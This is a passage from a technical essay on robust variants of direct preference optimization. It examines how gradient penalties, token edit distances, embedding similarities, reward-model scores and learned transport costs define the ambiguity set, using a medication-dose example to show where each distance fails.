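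For well-separated pairs, the penalty is small because of the first-order approximation, and it is a poor guide to the actual worst case. Suppose a log-linear policy has one record with margin 10, whose feature difference $x$ has length 1 and points along the weight vector. At a radius of 0.1, the first-order penalty is 0.00005. But if the features can move freely, the adversary can move 0.25% of the probability a distance of 2, to a margin of −10, which raises the mean loss by 0.025, about 500 times as much. The log loss is flat at the record, so the gradient there is nearly zero and does not reflect the steep part of the loss farther away.

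The Lipschitz penalty and the label terms in the robust losses of TPO and DPO-PRO all discourage increasing a margin indefinitely, but the gradient penalty does not in the log-linear case with one aligned record. There, the squared gradient penalty is proportional to $\sigma(-m)^2m^2$, which rises until the margin $m$ reaches 1.28 and then falls back towards zero. Past 1.28 the penalty pushes the margin up further, so the total loss has no finite best margin, as in ordinary DPO. In a real network the slope of $h$ may grow faster than the margin, in which case the penalty would restrain the margin, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

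The factor $\beta^2$ matters when comparing experiments. Xu and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ for GPT-2 and 0.01 for the Llama models. For the same log-ratios and the same $\rho_o$, the squared penalty on a pair at margin zero is a hundred times weaker at the smaller $\beta$, whereas the root penalty would be ten times weaker. This comparison assumes fixed log-ratios, but a model trained with $\beta=0.01$ has to change its log-ratios ten times as much to reach the same margin, and their gradients probably grow too.

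### Differentiating a gradient

Ordinary DPO runs each record forward through the model, then backward once to compute the parameter gradient. WDPO's loss itself contains a gradient, so it needs two backward passes. The first runs back to the token embeddings, storing every step, and computes the gradient whose squared norm the penalty uses. The second runs back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass to reach the parameters. Storing the steps takes memory as well as time.

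Ordinary DPO can compute the reference policy's probabilities once and save them, because they depend only on the text. If the input gradient also passes through the reference policy, that model has to run forward and backward at every training step.

Xu and colleagues list WDPO's two gradient computations as a limitation that may make it hard to scale. They used WDPO to train the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models on eight H100 graphics processors, but ran only the KL version for the 8-billion-parameter model, citing limited resources. The KL version, like the label penalties of TPO and DPO-PRO, needs no input gradient.

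The squared penalty can also be trained without differentiating a gradient. Its parameter gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho_o\|\nabla_z l(z;\theta)\|^2=2\rho_o\,\big(\nabla_\theta\nabla_z l\big)\,\nabla_z l.$$

This is the first-order change in $\nabla_\theta l$ when the record shifts by $\delta=2\rho_o\nabla_z l$, the adversary's own shift. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\,l(z;\theta)+\rho_o\|\nabla_z l(z;\theta)\|^2\,\big]\approx\nabla_\theta\, l(z+\delta;\theta),$$

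with $\delta$ held constant and an error of order $\rho_o^2$. One can therefore compute the shift with an ordinary backward pass, add it to the embeddings, and take an ordinary training step on the shifted record. For the trained model this costs about twice as much as DPO and needs no stored backward pass. Training on inputs shifted to raise the loss is known as adversarial training, and Gao and colleagues list *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) among the works that apply Wasserstein robustness to it.

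WDPO can be seen as training on the collected preferences with slightly shifted embeddings. In the illustrative example, the shift is 0.05, spread over all the tokens of the record, and the annotator's label does not change.

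## Counting token edits as the distance between responses

The gradient penalty shifts embeddings to points that correspond to no text. If distance instead counts changed tokens, the adversary can only move a record to another real string, and each move has a distance of at least one token.

### Hamming and Levenshtein distance

The Hamming distance between two responses of equal length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The Levenshtein distance also handles responses of different lengths. It is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one response into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it recursively. If one response is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise, with $a_1$ for the first token of $a$ and $a_{2:}$ for the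 rest,

$$d(a,b)=\begin{cases}d(a_{2:},b_{2:}) & \text{if } a_1=b_1,\\ 1+\min\{\,d(a_{2:},b),\;d(a,b_{2:}),\;d(a_{2:},b_{2:})\,\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The three terms in the minimum stand for deleting, inserting and substituting a token. Filling in a table of these values takes about 160,000 small steps for two responses of 400 tokens each. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the Levenshtein distance is a metric.

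Many authors normalize the distance, for example by dividing it by the length of the longer response to get a number between 0 and 1. The result is no longer a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The responses "is it" and "it is" differ in both words, so their normalized distance is 1, but each is one edit away from "it is it", at a normalized distance of 1/3, and these two distances sum to only 2/3. The duality of Zhang and colleagues still applies, since it doesn't require the triangle inequality. The more important effect is that changing a single token in a long response produces a very small distance. The distance is 0.125 for an answer of eight tokens and 0.0025 for one of 400.

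Under either distance, the ball around a response contains only real strings, but hardly any of them are sentences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 100 tokens has about 10 million neighbours by one substitution, another 10 million by one insertion, and at most 100 by one deletion. Two substitutions already give about $5\times10^{13}$ strings. Nearly all of them are garbled, like "The total is 10 lamp in a day." DPO does not train on such strings, so their log-ratios need not reflect quality, and the adversary can pick the string with the most extreme log-ratio.

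### A dose with one digit changed

For example, suppose the prompt is "The label says 5 ml twice a day. How much is that in a day?" and the preferred response is "The total is 10 ml in a day." This response has eight tokens if each word counts as one token and the full stop is ignored. The adversary might replace it with any of three others. Two of them have a different length, so the Hamming distances in the table assume that the shorter response is padded with blanks.

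| Replacement | Hamming | Levenshtein | Normalized Levenshtein | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is 40 ml in a day." | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | four times too high |
| "The total is only 10 ml in a day." | 6 | 1 | 0.111 | correct |
| "That makes ten millilitres daily." | 8 | 8 | 1 | correct |

Inserting "only" shifts every later word by one place, so the Hamming distance is 6 for a trivial change. The Levenshtein distance avoids this problem, but it is still 1 for the wrong dose and 8 for the faithful paraphrase, the largest distance possible between responses of eight and five words. A finer tokenizer would not help, because it can split "millilitres" into several tokens while "10" and "40" still differ in one.

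At $p=1$ and a radius of 1, the ambiguity set therefore contains a dataset in which every annotator prefers the fourfold dose. It excludes the dataset in which every annotator prefers the paraphrase of the same advice, because including it requires a radius of 8. People in another region might well prefer different wording, but no group of users would prefer the wrong dose.

As training teaches the model to give the wrong dose a lower log-ratio, the adversary gains more by substituting it for the preferred response. Let $\beta=0.1$, and suppose the log-ratio is 2 for the correct answer, 1 for the paraphrase, −6 for the wrong dose and −2 for the rejected response. The record's margin is 0.4 and its loss is 0.513. Replacing the preferred response with the paraphrase raises the loss to 0.554, a gain of 0.005 per edit. Replacing it with the wrong dose raises the loss to 0.913, a gain of 0.400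 for one edit. To reduce the worst-case loss, training has to raise the log-ratio of the wrong dose or further lower that of the rejected response.

### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

Most preference pairs differ by far more than one edit. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built several datasets from 60,000 prompts and measured the Levenshtein distance in tokens between the two responses in each pair. The average was 370 when both responses came from the same Gemma model and 542 when one came from Gemma and the other from Mistral.

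Close pairs can isolate a single error, and some developers create them deliberately. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) has a stronger model revise a losing response as little as possible, then uses the Levenshtein distance to check that the pairs are close. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a corrected program as the preferred response and the version before the last debugging step as the rejected one.

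The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. Tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel in the margin. If the correct dose is the preferred response and the fourfold dose the rejected one, "The total is" cancels, and the margin depends only on the choice between "10" and "40" and the small effect of that choice on the words that follow.

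DPO rewards only the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the preferred response falls from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected response falls from −11 to −20. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin rises from 0 to 0.7, even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred response. The lost probability must go to other responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They credit Pal and colleagues (2024) with suggesting that a low normalized edit distance between the responses causes it. Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, changes the loss so that the preferred response keeps its probability. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, describes the method's advantage over DPO as largest on pairs with small edit distances.

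Razin and colleagues tested the suggestion. They ranked the pairs of a public dataset by normalized edit distance, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained three models with DPO on each subset. The preferred responses became more probable in nearly all the subsets, and the few decreases were minor. Edit distance therefore did not predict the problem, but a score computed from the model's hidden states did. Since responses in such datasets typically differ in hundreds of tokens, the test is weaker evidence about pairs that differ in only one.

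Their experiments with single-token answers come closer to that case. They trained each model on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When it learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but the tokens with notable gains were variants of "Yes" with a leading space. Both pairs are one token edit apart, so the edit distance does not distinguish a pair whose training pushes the model towards the opposite answer from one whose training leaves the meaning unchanged.

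On ordinary data, smaller distances seem to help. Huang and Goyal trained models on many datasets and found a correlation of −0.51 between the average edit distance within pairs and the improvement on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. This does not isolate the effect of distance, because pairs with small distances often come from a single model and also have similar probabilities under the reference policy. Still, other methods also focus training on the tokens that differ. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds those tokens with Levenshtein alignment and gives them more weight in the loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes DPO on pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, in which the developers masked everything except the formatting.

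Robustness to token edits limits the margin most for pairs that differ by few tokens. If one edit can change the margin by at most 0.01, then a pair whose responses are $D$ edits apart has a margin of at most $0.01D$, since $D$ edits make the responses identical and identical responses have a margin of zero. A pair 427 edits apart can reach a margin of 4.27, but a pair one edit apart can reach only 0.01, so the model would predict that annotators choose the correct dose over the fourfold one 50.2% of the time.

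### Searching for the worst edit

With whole-token edits there is no gradient with respect to the record, so the adversary has to search for the string $z'$ that maximizes $l(z')-\eta\,d(z_i,z')^p$. Training can then take an ordinary DPO step on that string. The search takes most of the computation, because trying all single edits of one 100-token response means running about 20 million strings through both the trained model and the reference policy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention a method that checks all single edits for small text classifiers, where even editing characters instead of tokens can require tens of thousands of forward passes per text.

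One forward pass of a language model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. That pass can score all 10 million substitutions by their effect on the substituted token, but not by their effect on later tokens. The adversary could then score the 50 most promising candidates in full, which adds 50 forward passes per response for each model, but the worst edit may not be among them.

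One can also have a language model write, say, 20 paraphrases of each response and set the distance to every other text to infinity. For 60,000 preference pairs, this means scoring 2.4 million paraphrases per pass over the data, compared with 120,000 responses for ordinary DPO. The adversary would then choose among sentences that people might write, with labels that still make sense. But the edit distance would matter little, because the paraphrasing model would determine which texts are available.

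The search is easy in one case, which Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, work out for logistic regression on data such as medical records, where many features are categories and not numbers. Their ground metric adds up a norm for the numerical features, a count of the categorical features that differ, and a label-flip cost $\kappa$. They also allow a power of the count. Since each feature contributes separately to the margin, the adversary can proceed as follows:

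1. For each feature, find the value that lowers the margin most.
2. Sort the features by how much that change lowers the margin.
3. Change the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and keep the best result.

Suppose a record has a margin of 0.5 and three categorical features, whose worst values lower the margin by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The adversary pays a penalty of 0.1 per changed feature and changes the most harmful features first. The logistic loss minus the penalty is 0.474 with no changes, 0.644 with one, 0.713 with two and 0.674 with three, so the adversary changes two. It compares only these four candidates, however many values each feature has. In a language model, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so the two worst single edits may not form the worst pair.

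Selvi and colleagues prove that the robust problem is strongly NP-hard for general losses, even with a single record, but solvable in polynomial time for the log loss. They also prove that no penalty on the parameters reproduces the robust problem, even when $\kappa$ goes to infinity. An example with one binary feature $x$, equal to 1 or −1, shows why. Let its weight be 1 and the label be +1. If the record has $x=1$, changing the feature raises the loss by 1. At a radius of 0.2 with the label fixed, the adversary changes it for a fifth of the probability and raises the average loss by 0.2. If the record has $x=-1$, the feature is already at its worst value and the adversary gains nothing. The parameters are the same in both cases, so a penalty that depends only on them cannot equal both 0.2 and 0. The Lipschitz penalty adds the same amount in both cases because it is calculated as if every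 record could always move further.

Selvi and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring this. When they treated a feature that takes only the values −1 and 1 as a continuous number, the worst-case distribution for 250 records put some probability on the value 15,312. The resulting estimates of the weight were far too small, and the true weight lay outside the confidence region at every sample size. On 14 public datasets with categorical features, one of their discrete robust models had the lowest classification error, or tied for it, on 12. These results are a good argument for limiting the adversary to possible inputs, but every combination of categories in their data is a legitimate record, whereas the possible strings in text include the fourfold dose and "10 lamp in a day".

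### Certificates under edit distance

Research on text classifiers has produced guarantees for the same kind of ball. A certificate of radius $r$ guarantees that at most $r$ edits to a given text cannot change its predicted class. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains certificates by randomized smoothing. It deletes each word of the text with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, classifies what remains, repeats this thousands of times, and predicts the most frequent class.

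If someone edits $r$ words, the random deletions remove all the edited words with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, leaving the same text as without the edits. Otherwise, the classifier's output could change arbitrarily, so the winning class can lose at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$ of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most as much. The prediction is therefore guaranteed not to change if the gap between their vote shares exceeds $2(1-p_{\text{del}}^r)$. With $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$ and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the gap is 0.9. Five edits can reduce it by at most 0.82, but six could reduce it by 0.94, so the certified radius is 5.

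Huang and colleagues count a wrong prediction as radius zero. Their medians over the test sets are small:

| Dataset | Mean length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
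| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The balls still contain a huge number of strings, from about $10^{12}$ for AG-News to $10^{54}$ for SatNews, but a radius of 8 does not cover the rewording of one long sentence. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of words from longer texts, which raises the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average. They describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Accuracy falls most on film reviews, and *CERT-ED* suggests that this is because sentiment may depend on single words such as "not". A guarantee that the output stays the same under small edits is poorly suited to a classifier whose output should change when one word changes.

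Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid random sampling by bounding how much one character edit can change the difference between two class scores in a convolutional classifier. This bound is a Lipschitz constant in Levenshtein distance, and dividing the score difference by it gives a certified radius from a single forward pass. The method guarantees a correct answer for 38.8% of AG-News texts at one edit and 13.9% at two. A similar bound for the DPO loss would make the Lipschitz penalty computable under edit distance, but theirs does not cover the transformers that DPO trains.

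Randomized smoothing is difficult to apply to generated text because the outputs are sequences, not classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a classifier that sorts the outputs, for instance into harmful and harmless, so that the certificate applies to the class and not to the wording. Smoothing also takes a lot of compute because it calls a large model repeatedly. *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method for language models, tries to reduce that compute.

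The deletion argument also extends to preferences. If we average the model's predicted probability $\sigma(m)$ that annotators choose the first response over random deletions of words from both responses, the result lies between 0 and 1, so $r$ edits change it by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r \le r(1-p_{\text{del}})$. At $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the mean of this smoothed probability therefore changes by at most $0.1\rho$ on any dataset within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the original, with $p=1$ and fixed labels.

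The guarantee is useless when the two responses differ only in the dose. Swapping the correct dose and the fourfold dose takes two edits, and it changes the smoothed probability $f$ of choosing the correct one to $1-f$. Two edits can change $f$ by at most $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so $f$ cannot exceed 0.595, even if every annotator in the data chose the correct dose.

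## Distances based on meaning, and costs learned from data

Edit distance places the fourfold dose one edit from the correct one because it does not account for what the tokens mean. A developer could instead compare embeddings of the two texts, compare their scores under a reward model, or fit a distance to data. Choosing among these requires a criterion for when two texts should count as close.

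### A test for distances between texts

Let $r^*(s,a)$ be the hidden reward behind annotators' choices in the Bradley-Terry model. A distance $d$ between responses is useful if the reward changes at most in proportion to it, so that for some constant $K$

$$|r^*(s,a)-r^*(s,b)|\le K\,d(a,b)$$

for any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. Moving a unit of probability from $a$ to $b$ then changes the mean reward by at most $K\,d(a,b)$. At $p=1$ the average distance moved is at most $\rho$, so the mean reward of the preferred responses shifts by at most $K\rho$ anywhere in the ball.

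For robust DPO, it matters whether a record's label still holds after its responses move. If they move a total distance $t$, the reward gap between them changes by at most $Kt$. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the probability that annotators agree with the label falls by at most $Kt/4$.

In the dose example, suppose the true rewards are 3 for the correct answer, 2.8 for its paraphrase, 0 for the rejected response and −5 for the fourfold dose. One edit turns the correct answer into the fourfold dose, so $K$ is at least 8 per edit. Annotators agree with the original label with probability 0.953 and with the altered record's label with probability 0.007. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can make this edit in a tenth of the records. Under a distance with $K=1$, the fourfold dose is at least 8 away from the correct answer, so at the same radius the adversary can make the change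 in at most 1.25% of the records.

A useful distance must pass the test and also be small between answers that people value equally. A distance of 1 between any two different texts passes with $K=8$, but it puts the paraphrase as far away as the wrong dose. The smallest distance that passes with $K=1$ is the reward gap itself, $|r^*(s,a)-r^*(s,b)|$, which is 0.2 for the paraphrase and 8 for the wrong dose.

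This makes the test partly circular. To confirm that a distance passes, a developer needs an upper bound on the reward gap between any two texts, and a developer who knew $r^*$ could train on it directly. But a distance only has to reflect how large the gap could be, not which text is better. Someone who knows nothing about the medicine can still tell that changing the number matters more than changing the sentence around it. The preference data are then needed only to determine which text is better.

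Choosing a distance is harder when populations have different rewards. For a label to stay correct for every group, the distance between two texts must be at least proportional to the largest reward gap that any group sees between them. At a small radius, changing the texts then produces only datasets that express nearly the same preferences as the original for every group. Such a distance therefore protects against rewording, and changes in preference can enter the ambiguity set only through label flips.

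### Sentence embeddings and token alignment

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector of fixed length. The usual way to compare two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine distance is

$$1-\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. It violates the triangle inequality, since vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have distances of 0.5 between neighbours but 1.5 between the first and last. Duality does not require the triangle inequality, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses transport costs that are not metrics.

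Cosine distance's upper limit of 2 is a more serious defect. In the earlier example, each copy of a filler token lowers the margin by 0.05, so adding a thousand copies raises the loss by about 50. This changes the text by an edit distance of 1,000 but a cosine distance of at most 2. Without a maximum length, the adversary can raise the loss without limit at any positive radius, so a designer would have to add a separate penalty for length.

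Cosine distance between embeddings tends to be small for some of the changes that matter most, such as a negation, a different number or an antonym. Encoders learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "safe" and "unsafe" appear in similar contexts, as do "10" and "40". A single vector can also hold only limited detail about a long answer, so one changed digit may barely affect it.

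BERTScore, a similarity measure from 2020, compares texts token by token. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on its context. Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other text. If the responses $a$ and $b$ have token vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score is

$$R=\frac1{|a|}\sum_i\max_j\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad P=\frac1{|b|}\sum_j\max_i\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

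The correct dose and the fourfold dose share seven of their eight tokens. If the shared tokens have identical vectors in both texts and the cosine between "10" and "40" is 0.8, then $F=7.8/8=0.975$ and the distance $1-F$ is 0.025. "That makes ten millilitres daily." would be closer only if its tokens matched those of the original with an average cosine above 0.975. Even if "10" and "40" had a cosine of zero, the distance would be no larger than the normalized edit distance, which shrinks as responses get longer. Better token vectors cannot fix this, because the score is an average in which the token that changes the dose has the same weight as any other.

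Researchers use embedding similarity to check that a rewording has kept its meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for some of their automatic rewordings, including one that deletes a random word. They acknowledge that these rewordings may not preserve meaning perfectly, and a 100-word answer would probably pass the check after losing its only "not". This is acceptable for a benchmark, where such accidents are rare, but an adversary looks for them.

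### Distances from a reward model

A developer could also define the distance between two responses as the gap between their scores under a trained reward model. This is the smallest distance that passes the test, except that it uses an estimate of the reward instead of the true reward. It works only if rewording a response leaves its score nearly unchanged.

Wu and colleagues tested this on ten leading reward models. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better response higher, and applied 28 transformations that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or extra quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. On math problems, changing only the format of the final answer lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

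They also trained a reward model with an extra loss term that penalizes it for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. This trains the model directly to pass the test, at least for paraphrases. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Subset | Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, transformed | Points lost to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
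| Chat | With paraphrase term | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 |
| Chat, hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Chat, hard | With paraphrase term | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Safety | With paraphrase term | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | With paraphrase term | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 |

The term reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing on two of the four subsets and hardly changed it on the other two. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four, and on the safety subset the new model was less accurate on the transformed pairs too. Still, when Wu and colleagues used such models to train language models, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs from language models trained with a standard reward model.

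These are changes in ranking, but a changed ranking implies a minimum change in score. If the preferred response scores $g$ higher before rewording and no higher afterwards, at least one of the two scores must have changed by $g/2$ or more. Under the score-based distance, the response whose score changed that much is at least half as far from its own rewording as from the competing response.

The opposite error, placing different texts too close together, is worse for robust training. Two texts with equal scores are at distance zero, so if the reward model scores nonsense as highly as a good answer, the adversary can substitute the nonsense without adding any distance. Style is a likely source of such errors. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on subtle differences in content and on resistance to style, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the worse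 answer.

*RM-Bench* also found that models trained with DPO did better than conventional reward models, which suggests taking the distance from the DPO model itself, as the difference $\beta\,|g(a)-g(b)|$ between two responses' scaled log-ratios. If that model is still in training, however, the Lipschitz penalty would put almost no pressure on it to make its log-ratios less sensitive to small changes in wording, because the distances would grow with that sensitivity. A move of distance $t$ could never change the margin by more than $t$, so the loss could never rise by more than one unit per unit of distance, and the penalty would be at most $\rho$ for every model.

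Any distance computed from the model being trained has some of this problem. Multiplying every last-layer vector by ten and dividing the output weights by ten leaves all probabilities unchanged but makes every Euclidean distance between those vectors ten times larger. A fixed radius then covers a much smaller set of datasets. WDPO's gradient penalty can be affected in the same way, because it measures shifts in the model's own token embeddings. Using a frozen copy of the reference policy or a separate encoder would keep the distances fixed.

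### Hidden states and likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues tested similarity measures directly, but for a different purpose: predicting which pairs make DPO lower the probability of the preferred response. Edit distance did not predict this, and neither did the inner product between the last hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. A hidden state is the vector a language model computes after reading a text up to some point. A third measure, also built from hidden states, ranked the subsets of their main dataset exactly by how much probability the preferred responses lost.

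That measure is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2.$$

Razin and colleagues derive the score from a simplified model of training in which gradient descent adjusts the hidden states directly. In this model, how fast the preferred response's log-probability falls depends on a weighted sum of inner products, some between the hidden states of the two responses and some among the hidden states of the preferred one. The weights were mostly positive in real models, and setting them all to 1 gives the score.

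The same analysis explains how training on two similar answers can favour one with the opposite meaning. When each response is a single token, the other tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, suppose the preferred token "No" has the vector (1, 0.2) and the rejected token "Never" has (1.2, −0.3), where a positive first coordinate stands for refusal. The shared meaning cancels in the difference, (−0.2, 0.5), which points slightly towards agreement. Its inner product is 0.35 with a vector of (−1, 0.3) for "Yes" and −0.15 with a vector of (1, 0.1) for "Nope", so "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "Nope".

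CHES would not work as a transport cost because it can be negative and swapping the two responses can change it. It also depends on length. With $H^+=(2,1)$, the score is −1 when $H^-=(1,2)$, but 3 when the rejected response is twice as long and $H^-=(2,4)$. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a version normalized by length to filter data.

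They applied that version to safety training. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores prevented this drop. The score tended to rank pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, as more similar than mixed pairs. Hidden states can capture at least this coarse difference in meaning when combined in the right way.

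This gives a semantic distance one possible advantage in robust DPO, which keeps margins small for pairs that are close together. With a semantic distance, these are pairs with nearly the same meaning, the kind that caused displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments, whereas with edit distance they are near-copies such as the two doses. Nobody seems to have tested whether robust training with a semantic distance prevents displacement, and the failure of the last hidden state suggests that the result would depend heavily on the choice of distance.

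### Semantic costs without an adversary

Two methods already use semantic transport costs in training language models, but neither involves an ambiguity set.

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) replaces the usual KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference policy, with a Wasserstein distance between the two next-token distributions. The KL penalty ignores whether probability has moved from "cat" to "kitten" or from "cat" to "table". In the Wasserstein distance, the transport cost between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the reference model, which stay fixed during training. For speed, the method allows moves only between a token and its 512 nearest neighbours, and keeps only the 128 most probable tokens of each distribution. The dual problem gives a penalty for each token, which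 the method subtracts from the reward. Each training step takes 2.5% longer than with the KL penalty.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred the new method's output to that of the KL-trained model in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. To test whether the penalty tracks meaning, Na and colleagues compared it with the BERTScore between responses from the reference policy and from the trained one. A higher penalty should go with a lower BERTScore, so they correlated the score with the negative of the penalty:

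| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| Wasserstein | 0.216 | 0.175 |

The Wasserstein penalty correlates better with BERTScore than the KL penalty does, clearly so on dialogue, but a correlation of 0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore. On summaries, the two penalties have a correlation of 0.917 with each other. The win rates did improve, but it is less certain that the improvement comes from a better measure of meaning. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave a win rate of 64.4% against the KL model on summaries, which differs from the Euclidean result by less than the spread between runs.

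A rough cost does limited harm here. If the embeddings wrongly place "10" near "40", the trained model can move probability from one to the other at a low penalty, but the reward model should still give the result a lower score. In an ambiguity set, only the distance limits such moves, and the adversary picks the ones for which the distance is most wrong.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) introduce OTPO in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*. Ordinary DPO gives all tokens equal weight in the loss, while OTPO sets the weights by transporting one response of a pair onto the other. It computes the distance between the last-layer hidden states of each token in the preferred response and each token in the rejected one. It then finds a plan that matches tokens at low total cost while keeping the weights close to equal. A token's weight is the probability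 the plan sends from or to it, rescaled so that each response's weights add up to the length of the shorter response.

Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response therefore count more. Li and colleagues reason that the parts on which two answers agree are likely to address the question. In their example about the capital of France, "Paris" has a weight of 1.24 in the preferred response and 1.13 in the rejected one, while the names of three writers in the rejected response have weights between 0.55 and 0.77. But the opening word "The" has the highest weight, 1.48. Li and colleagues report gains of up to 10.9% over DPO in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

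This reasoning suits long answers that differ in wording and relevance. It leads to the wrong conclusion for the two doses, because the preference depends entirely on the tokens "10" and "40", which are the ones with no exact counterpart. OTPO's success is evidence that hidden-state distances help match related passages, but distinguishing a safe answer from an unsafe one is a different task.

### Fitting the cost to data

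Instead of choosing an encoder, one can learn the transport cost. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for classification. They use the Mahalanobis distance

$$d_\Lambda(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^\top\Lambda\,(x-x')},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ sets how much each direction counts. They collect pairs of nearby points with the same label, which should be close, and pairs with different labels, which should be far apart. They then choose $\Lambda$ to minimize the total squared distance over the first kind of pair while keeping the total over the second kind above a fixed amount. Changing a label has infinite cost. The learned distance is long in directions that affect the label and short in directions that do not, so the adversary mostly moves points in irrelevant directions, and the model learns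 not to rely on them. Blanchet and colleagues report better predictions than standard methods on a range of datasets.

Applied to preferences, the method can protect against the wrong change. Take again the emotions experiment of Xu and colleagues, whose training labels give fear a weight of 0.9 and anger 0.1. Describe each record by how much better its first response is on fear and on anger. Suppose that records with the same label differ by 0.1 on fear and 2 on anger, and records with different labels differ by 2 on fear and 1 on anger. If $\Lambda$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_a$, the problem for one pair of each kind is

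$$\min\;0.01\,\lambda_f+4\,\lambda_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad 4\,\lambda_f+\lambda_a\ge1,\quad \lambda_f,\lambda_a\ge0.$$

The solution is $\lambda_f=0.25$ and $\lambda_a=0$. Changes in anger now add nothing to the distance, so the adversary can make them without limit, and the robust model has to give anger zero weight. Suppose the population then shifts to a weight of 0.9 on anger and 0.1 on fear. The new annotators prefer a response that is better by 2 on anger and worse by 0.1 on fear with probability 0.857. A model with the original weights still favours this response by a margin of 0.11, but the robust model has a margin of −0.09. Here, learning the distance from the current labels has made the model less able to handle a later change in preferences.

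The zero in this solution comes from the form of the problem. The objective and the single constraint are both linear in $\Lambda$, so there is always a solution that measures distance along one direction only. Blanchet and colleagues also require that the cost be zero only between identical points, so a designer would have to add a minimum cost in every direction.
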